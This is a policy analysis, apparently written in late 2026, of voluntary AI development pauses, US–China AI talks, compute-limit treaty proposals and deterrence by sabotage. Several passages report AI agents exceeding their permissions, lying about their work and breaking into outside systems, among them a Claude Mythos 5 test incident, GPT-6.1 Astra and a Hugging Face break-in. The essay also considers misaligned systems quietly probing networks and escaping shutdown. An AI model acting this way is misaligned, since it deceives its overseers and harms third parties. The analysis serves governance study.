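| September, OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | About seven weeks before a replacement was on sale | That the model never went on sale | Google and Anthropic went on releasing models |
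| November, Anthropic | Delayed its next main training run, paused general releases and began a 14-day wait on internal use | At least six weeks on the next model | METR's team inside the company could confirm much of it | No rival seems to have adopted the same wait |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) writes that Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The two pauses may well have overlapped. If so, they were the closest the industry came to a shared pause, although each company was repairing its own systems and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

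OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The August pause therefore slowed the company but did not keep its flagship model off the market for long.

The September pause was broader. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive and reassigned the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He and Altman also wrote that the pause in training hurt OpenAI competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, but they didn't say by how much. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they used the episode as an example of how hard such decisions are when a company doesn't know whether other laboratories apply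 comparable standards.

### The agreement of 12 September

The nearest thing to a joint commitment was a series of public statements by AI company leaders on a single Saturday, described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through.

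The executives left out nearly everything an agreement would need, including a speed, a starting date and a test result that would make them stop. The only concrete promise was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic made it and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Two days later Altman explained what he had agreed to. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, in a post quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He expected progress to remain rapid but accepted that precautions would make it slower than it could be. As an example of a new precaution, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. That comes earlier than a check before release, and Altman hoped other developers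 would do something similar. He also said companies didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote late that Saturday, people would know their effort was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress had started to call for action against AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

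Ten days after his essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release was consistent with pacing as Altman defined it, since nobody had promised to stop releasing models, but it also shows how little anyone had committed to by using the word.

Google and Meta are harder to assess because they have said less. Hassabis endorsed the direction, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models by mid-November. It did hold back at least one model, Argon, for a while; thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Argon was still in its evaluation period in late October. Meta AI's chief scientist signed the July statement, but Meta was not among the four companies whose leaders spoke up on 12 September. Three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, though he also said that Meta had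 delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Neither company appears to have announced a pause in training like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Either could have paused privately or had fewer problems to repair.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's decision to go public produced unusually direct evidence of the pressure on a developer, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks to investors and can be sued if they leave out something important.

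Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft of the filing in September. In it, Anthropic wrote that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a company can't stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. In the version it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

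Anthropic's fixed costs add to the pressure. Since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. It owes most of this even if its models sell poorly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that slower growth than expected could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default. Some of the money goes to a direct competitor, Musk's company, which Anthropic has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

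thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will do the rest of pacing only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep any wait on internal use short.

However, a prospectus doesn't necessarily show what a company plans to do, because lawyers list dangers that may never happen. thezvi also thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic took steps that the document had given investors little reason to expect.

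#### What six weeks might cost

On 30 November Amodei announced the delayed training run and the 14-day wait. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. If Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, he will extend the delay. He said no incident had prompted it.

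Nobody has published an estimate of what this will cost, but Anthropic's sales give a rough idea. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. Suppose that a six-week delay holds up all growth for six weeks, after which sales grow at 45% a quarter again. From then on, they would be

1 − 1.45^(−42/92) ≈ 16%

lower than they would have been, or about $2.6 billion a quarter at the level of the third quarter. The real loss could be smaller, because existing models would keep gaining customers and the chips meant for training could serve them. It could also be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

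Anthropic could afford a loss of that size. thezvi puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at the end of June, before the share sale. Investors didn't visibly punish the announcement either. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but they were up about 10% that day, at $101.10. A single day's price reflects many other things, so this doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But it gives executives who expected investors to punish any slowdown one example in which the share price rose.

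### Is restraint becoming normal?

There is a reasonable case that commercial rivals are holding back more than they used to. In February 2025 Anthropic found it painful to delay a model's release for less than a week. In 2026 it delayed a training run for at least six weeks, by its own account without an incident forcing it to, and OpenAI abandoned a finished model that it could have sold. Developers have also begun to apply restraint during training and internal use, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began. Some practices have spread between rivals, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top predicts. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting evaluators, and Anthropic disclosed a pause in training soon after OpenAI did.

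Amodei says this is part of a longer pattern in which Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can't easily test that claim because they would need to know what the company would have done otherwise.

A sceptic could say that the companies gave up little by holding back and did so at convenient times. The August pauses followed embarrassing break-ins, and the September statements came as Congress was growing restless. OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 may have had both a safety motive and a commercial one. Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

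The amounts also look small compared with the growth they are supposed to restrain. If AI doubles a company's speed, slightly more than METR found at Anthropic, the company could stop all development for six weeks a year and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year without AI. Anthropic delayed only one training run, while other work continued. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

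Most of these measures would also have made commercial sense without any safety concern. A company about to sell shares wants to fix its security holes. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI had business reasons as well as safety reasons to rework GPT-6.1 Astra. These episodes show that developers will accept a delay to repair a visible fault. They are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that worked well and sold well but might be hiding a fault. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general use is closer to that case, because the model worked very well. But the danger was an ability that anyone could demonstrate, and a similar model went on general release less than three months later.

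The evidence therefore partly supports both readings. Two of the leading developers have become more willing to stop when they find a problem and to say so publicly. There is much less evidence that they would stop for long, that they would stop when the danger was uncertain, or that the others would join them. METR's access to Anthropic could improve the evidence on at least one point, since its team can see whether the company keeps to the 14 days when a new model would be most useful to its researchers.

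### The chance of a voluntary joint pause

Forecasters have made many numerical forecasts of when AI will reach various abilities, but there don't seem to be any well-known ones for a voluntary pause by all the frontier developers. Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who think no leading laboratory would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. OpenAI slowed down in September and says it lost ground by doing so, which counts against the strongest form of this view.

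But separate acts of restraint don't amount to a joint pause. If five developers each paused independently for a tenth of the year, all five would be paused at the same time for an average of 0.1⁵ of the year, or about five minutes. A joint pause long enough to be useful would need either an agreement or an event that frightened all of them at once. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training in the same summer because their agents had caused similar trouble within a few months. A worse incident might bring in the other American developers, but a joint pause would also require it to alarm people in China.

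## Could the United States and China hold back together?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. A joint limit on training is technically conceivable because training a frontier model takes many chips, which inspectors can count. But no court could enforce the limit, and each government would have to believe that the other also feared losing control of AI.

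### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI development. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After the visit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so its statements about SI aren't only about systems that surpass people.

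The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), lists the same two results but uses the term "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, also run this dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Their involvement gives the dialogue senior attention, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

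China had wanted something broader. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that a journalist asked a Foreign Ministry spokesman whether the arrangement was closer to American ideas. The spokesman repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to talk to Washington directly. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", but he didn't say that this required going more slowly.

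The talks moved a little further in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) calls the outcome "minimum guardrails", but the one specific commitment Bessent described afterwards was narrower. The leaders agreed that a person should always take part in the decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This could prevent a terrible mistake in a crisis, but it doesn't restrict how either country trains AI, and it would do nothing about agents that break into other people's computers without being told to.

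#### What a warning channel needs

An incident channel helps with the first step of correction, which is noticing that a system is behaving badly. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had shut down a Chinese hospital instead, officials in Beijing could have spent that week wondering whether the American government had attacked it.

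In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The United States has no federal reporting requirement of this kind yet. Under California's law, companies report to a state office, so the federal official responsible for the channel might not hear of an incident in time to warn China.

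#### Britain's proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

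None of the four would limit speed, so a country could sign the compact and keep developing AI as fast as it can. The compact could still be useful, because its reporting and independent checks would provide much of the information needed for a later limit. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Burnham's warning that the world can't wait for the summit in November 2027. He needs the support of the US president, who posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

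### Why governments are harder to bind than companies

No court can penalise the United States or China for breaking a treaty the way it can penalise a company for breaking a contract or a law, so a treaty between them lasts only while both want it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that many earlier treaties on weapons and the environment let a country leave after giving notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't accept that it has left.

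Governments also keep secrets that companies can't. An embedded evaluator can read a company's internal records because the company, or one day the law, allows it, but neither country's military will let the other's experts look through its computers. A government could evade an agreement that covered only civilian developers by moving a training run to a military site, but if the agreement covered those sites too, inspectors might learn how the other side plans to fight.

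Each government may also doubt that the other is really afraid. A Chinese official who hears Trump dismiss the danger could reasonably conclude that an American offer to slow down would be a trick to protect the American lead. An American official could conclude that Xi gives up nothing by talking about human control, and that China would welcome a slowdown because it is behind. The two governments may disagree even when they use the same terms. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that they meant different things by "strategic stability".

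### Losing to a rival, or losing control

The usual argument against slowing down is that it would give the lead to an authoritarian state. A government with far better AI than anyone else might defeat other countries' armies and cyber defences, and could watch its own citizens so closely that they could never remove it. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a slowdown puts other people's freedom at risk, and China would have no reason to slow down in return.

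The reply is that a state gains nothing by winning with a system it can't control, because if AI takes over, it makes no difference which country ran the data centre.

A small example shows how far the reply goes. Suppose a government values being first with a superintelligence that stays under control at 1. It values the same success by its rival at 0.5, and a takeover at 0, whoever causes it. If either country races, the winner has a 40% chance of keeping control. If both hold back, the chance is 80%. Countries that behave alike are equally likely to be first, and a country that races always beats one that holds back. The government's expected results are:

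| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| It races | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The government does better by holding back if its rival does, because it would probably lose control of whatever it won by racing. But if the rival races, the government does better by racing too. The reply is therefore a good argument for an agreement, but not for slowing down alone.

Suppose one government is more optimistic and thinks a racing country has a 70% chance of keeping control. If its rival holds back, this government expects 0.70 from racing and 0.60 from keeping the agreement, so it would cheat. With these values, a government is tempted to cheat once it puts the chance of keeping control above 60%. If it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a takeover, the cutoff falls to 40%. Evidence that today's systems are hard to control could therefore do more than a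 promise to keep both governments from cheating, provided both believe it.

The reply also leaves out the period before control fails. A misaligned system might spend months finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks before it did anything its owners disliked. A government could see a military advantage in having such a system because it expected to switch the system off in time, but it might misjudge when to do so.

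### A ceiling on the size of training runs

The most detailed proposal for a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would supervise runs between that ceiling and a lower limit, and ban research that would let developers get around the ceiling. People could keep using existing models.

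Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could monitor. The table shows why the limit is so low, assuming that each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
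|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips needs as much electricity as a small city, which makes it hard to hide. A thousand chips use about as much as a large office building and could be hidden in the basement of one. That many chips could exceed the lower limit in a month but would need eight years to exceed the higher one. Governments could therefore check the higher limit mostly from outside, but it would permit more dangerous models than the lower limit, which would require inspectors to account for almost every chip.

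#### Counting the chips

Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new one as it leaves the factory. They could then visit a data centre and check whether the chips are still there. Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 300 entries at random from the register and look for those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

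1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This method can't find chips that were never on the register. Companies have already bought millions of chips that nobody tracked, and smugglers have taken some of them to China. A government that wanted a hidden reserve would have the best chance of building one before counting started.

#### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors also need to know whether a declared site is training a forbidden model. During pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, far more than when chips run a model to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore limit the cables between groups of chips, or measure the traffic on them without reading it.

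That works less well for reinforcement learning, which produces much of the recent progress, because a model attempting training tasks looks to an inspector much like one serving customers. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could also evade inspectors by buying training material that an outside company generated for it. The group would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' conversations. Inspectors would have to read contracts and talk to staff to enforce these bans, because counting chips wouldn't reveal violations.

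A ceiling on calculations also weakens with time because, as Finke notes, developers keep finding better data and methods. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a run at the same ceiling five years from now would achieve what takes 32 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient methods, although inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than chips.

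#### What happens on a breach

Finke describes two kinds of response in the existing proposals. In the usual kind, the other members impose sanctions or take the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would hurt the United States or China, but either country can veto action by the Council.

The other is technical. Each government would hold a digital key that the other's AI chips need to run, and could shut the chips down by withholding it. This penalty would be much faster than sanctions, but it would also give a foreign government power over hospitals and businesses that use the same chips. Nobody has built such a system on the necessary scale. Finke assumes it won't exist, and that countries would therefore keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

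### How a limit would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed limit only after experts broadly agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also require strong controls against misuse and a single global AI project under international supervision. A government that doubts even one of these conditions will be met would see the limit as a permanent ban.

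Finke looks for a more acceptable ending. He assumes a five-year limit on computing power among China and the members of NATO. At the start, these countries would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. If they couldn't agree on conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to race again would therefore only have to refuse every proposal and wait.

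Good conditions for lifting the limit are hard to write. A year without serious incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the safety of stronger models, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Test results can also be misleading. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

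Members could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened them. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to compete. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. But a member could secretly buy chips and prepare buildings, then give notice only when it was ready. The others would then have four months to catch up with a programme that might have started a year earlier. Finke would leave the clause out if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

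### Starting at home

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown before either has serious rules at home. A few weeks after publishing it, the project suggested that governments might do better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad. The American government could then learn to inspect its own companies before it had to persuade Chinese officials that the inspections work.

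The project thinks the rules it proposes for American companies would also suit an international deal, with some changes. Under the main rule, auditors inside each company would check how it divides its computing power among serving customers, published safety research and work on stronger models. The requirement to publish safety research could be especially useful between rivals, because Chinese researchers could read the American work and look for hidden progress in it without entering an American laboratory. A limit on each company's estimated risk would work less well internationally, since each government would suspect the other's assessors of choosing convenient numbers.

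Under the project's proposal, the United States would reciprocate if China adopted similar rules and could loosen its own limits if China accelerated. The penalty for a breach is that the other side stops holding back. This is easy to carry out and needs no court. But it only deters a government that expects its rival to notice the breach, and it responds to dangerous AI development in one country by permitting it in the other.

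### The missile inspectors of 1987

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

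This shows that military secrecy can give way when both governments badly want an agreement. Inspecting AI would be harder in some respects. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so one missile in the wrong place proved a breach. Chips have many permitted uses, so an inspector who finds 10,000 of them still has to find out what they are calculating. A model is also easier to move secretly than a missile, which leaves the factory on a railway wagon, because even a model with a trillion parameters takes up only about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

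The missiles were also easier to give up. Both countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads on submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles, so neither country's survival depended on the treaty. A government that limits its best AI has no similar substitute. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate also couldn't steal a missile, but an inspector with enough access to a data centre might be able to steal the model.

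The treaty had held for about three decades when the United States withdrew in 2019. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, Russia had denied it, and the two had argued for years. An AI agreement might have only months to settle such a dispute before the accused country had a decisive lead.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think governments could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a system that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

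In this arrangement, each side relies on its spies rather than on agreed verification, at least at first. A government that saw its rival go too far could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest putting data centres far from cities so that such an attack would kill fewer people.

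For the threat to work, a government has to detect the dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. If detecting it and being able to stop it each have a 50% chance, independently of the other, the project goes ahead 75% of the time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that detection is a serious weakness, because the decisive step may be a new method that doesn't show up in chips or electricity use. A government that isn't sure what its spies are missing might attack too early or too late.

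Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side waits because it can retaliate even after being hit, whereas waiting is dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, so each side has a reason to strike first. Supporters of the idea answer that governments already have both the means and the motive for sabotage, and that it is safer to discuss the limits openly than to discover them in a crisis.

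The threat could also make AI harder to correct. A developer that expects an attack will spread its chips over many hidden sites and keep copies of its models at each. Both steps would make it harder for outsiders to inspect the project and for its staff to shut down every copy of a misaligned model. A successful cyberattack might disable the tools that monitor a model while leaving the model running.

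### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which slows Chinese developers and means American companies could slow down for longer without losing the lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule against renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

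The controls complicate an agreement by encouraging China to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed this up. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it builds its own supply, although he thinks it is many years behind. American officials can use Nvidia's sales records to find out where its chips went. They have no such records for chips from Chinese factories, so the more of its own chips China makes, the more an agreement would depend on inspections inside China.

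China would also have to admit to owning chips it obtained illegally. Unless the agreement included an amnesty, honest reporting would expose the smugglers and their customers to punishment, so the chips would probably stay off the register.

The United States could also use its export controls to bargain. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He could offer them sooner in return for inspections of the buildings that house them. But the sale would strengthen China immediately, while the inspections would protect the United States only as long as China allowed them.

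Any limit would have to deal with this inequality. The United States would give up more under an equal ceiling, because it would lose much of the benefit of having more chips. A ceiling proportional to each country's present supply would keep China permanently behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took the second approach, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

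### How likely is a treaty?

There doesn't appear to be a well-known numerical forecast of whether the United States and China will agree to a binding limit on AI. Amodei wrote in September that the more ambitious forms of global agreement were unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relations. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

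An earlier arms negotiation gives a rough idea of how long a treaty might take. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles began in 1981, broke down for more than a year and produced a treaty in 1987. At that pace, the dialogue that began in September 2026 would produce a treaty in 2032. That is five years after the earliest date at which OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to help make fundamental advances in training methods.

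Governments can move faster after a crisis. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but had never agreed on inspections, so they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Both sides continued those tests for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on only the very largest data centres, which each country can already see by satellite. The United States and China could agree to that without admitting inspectors, but they would still have to trust each other about smaller data centres.
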